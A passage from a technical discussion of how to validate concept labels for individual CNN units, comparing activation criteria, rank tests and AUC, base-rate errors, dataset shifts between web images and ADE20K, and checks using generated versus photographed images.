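One unit, described as "crosswalk", was active on 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (88.7%) and on 28.9% of the others. In the held-out set, it was active on 43 of 47. Of the 20 units with confirmed descriptions, 19 passed the rank test. Dalal and colleagues call the 80% criterion "somewhat arbitrary".

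The criterion is weak because "active" means any activation above zero. In Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, 32 of 64 units met the criterion on another dataset, and 29 of these passed the rank test. The table shows three of the 32. The AUCs are calculated from the reported rank test results, since the test uses the same pairwise comparisons as the AUC.

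| Description | Active on its own pictures | Active on other pictures | Approximate AUC | Rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 81.3% | 23.4% | 0.94 | Passed |
| Cars (unit 61) | 90.0% | 45.5% | 0.77 | Passed |
| Cars (unit 28) | 97.5% | 72.8% | 0.57 | Failed |

Unit 28 did best on the 80% criterion and worst on the comparison because it is active on most pictures, whatever they show. The rank test detects this but is lenient, since an AUC of roughly 0.63 is enough to pass with 20 held-out pictures of the concept and about 630 others. Held-out pictures are also useful for the 80% criterion, as five of the 32 units fell below 80% on them, including three that had scored exactly 80% before.

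Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often units respond to pictures that don't show the described concept, and they present this rate as the chance that a detection is wrong. Their "buffet" unit exceeded 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and they infer that at most about 12.4% of its detections are mistaken. This confuses the chance that the unit fires on a picture without a buffet, $P(F \mid \bar C)$, with the chance that a picture it fires on has no buffet, $P(\bar C \mid F)$. If 1% of photographs show a buffet, and the unit exceeds the threshold on 84% of those, about 94% of its detections are mistakes.

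The same study shows that results can change even between two collections of ordinary images. It compared pictures from Google with photographs from ADE20K, the dataset used to train the network. The table shows how often the unit was active on pictures that didn't contain the concept. For "building", it shows how often two units were active together on such pictures.

| Description | Above zero, Google | Above zero, ADE20K | Above 40% of maximum, Google | Above 40% of maximum, ADE20K |
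|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 43.4% | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Central reservation | 85.0% | 44.9% | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Buffet | 32.7% | 40.1% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Crosswalk | 28.2% | 21.5% | 1.5% | 9.8% |

Dalal and colleagues report that the rate falls overall from Google images to ADE20K, but their combined test included only cases where an earlier test had already found a fall. For "buffet" and "crosswalk", the rate rose several-fold. A gap between generated images and photographs is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also measures the gap between two sets of photographs.

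Retrieved images need checking as well. The search by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues returned synthetic images among the photographs, and most of the crosswalk pictures they show as failing to activate the unit were computer-generated. Search engines also tend to put clear, typical examples first, so a set of product photographs of bow ties may be as unrepresentative as a generator's output. Labelled photographs that the description method never used are a better choice when enough of them exist.

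### Whether descriptions rank the same

Researchers often need only to choose the best of several descriptions. For this, the ranking matters more than the scores, and a shift that affects all generated images equally leaves the ranking as it was. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of description $i$, and there are $n$ descriptions without ties,

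$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five descriptions of one unit have these AUCs:

| Description | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bow tie | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Shirt collar | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Suit | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Necktie | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Face | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Only the first two descriptions change places, so $r_s$ is 0.9. But this changes which description ranks first, so a study should also report how often the two sets of images give the same top description. When they differ, the ranking from photographs is not necessarily right, because most of the bow ties in them probably appear with collars. Editing images to remove either the bow tie or the collar while keeping the other would give better evidence than either ranking.

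One can also correlate many units' scores on generated images with their scores on photographs, where each unit has its own description. Noise in the scores limits this correlation. If repeating the test with new photographs gives scores that correlate at 0.8 with the first ones, and repeating it with new generated images gives 0.9, the expected correlation between the two kinds of test is at most about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.85$. An observed correlation of 0.8 would then be close to this limit.

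Description methods can rank considerably differently on generated images than on photographs. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' evaluation, Describe-and-Dissect came last of four on generated images but second on photographs, although a software bug and the use of different scores may explain part of this. A clean test of whether rankings carry over would use the same score and descriptions and similar controls for both kinds of image, and change only how the positive images were made.

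### Agreement across generators

Repeating a test with other generators helps to rule out a quirk of a single generator. It is less useful for checking typicality, because all the generators may put bow ties on men in suits. The table compares what several checks can reveal about each problem.

| Check | Trace of the tool | Images too typical | Combination missing from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
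| Another generator | Reveals it unless both leave the same trace | Often misses it | Can repeat the result |
| Retrieved web photographs | Reveal it | May miss it, since search results are typical too | Usually cannot test it |
| Random labelled photographs | Reveal it | Reveal it | Cannot test it |
| Pasted or rendered images | Reveal it unless they have a similar flaw | Reveal it if the researcher varies the scene | Can repeat the result |

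When existing photographs lack a combination of features, the best evidence is agreement between tools that work differently. If a unit responds to a generated dog in a bow tie, a photograph of a dog with a bow tie pasted on, and a rendered dog wearing one, the three images are unlikely to share an artefact that explains the response. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by staging the scene and photographing it, which would be quite easy for a dog in a bow tie. Leclerc and colleagues did this when they recreated their renders in a real room.
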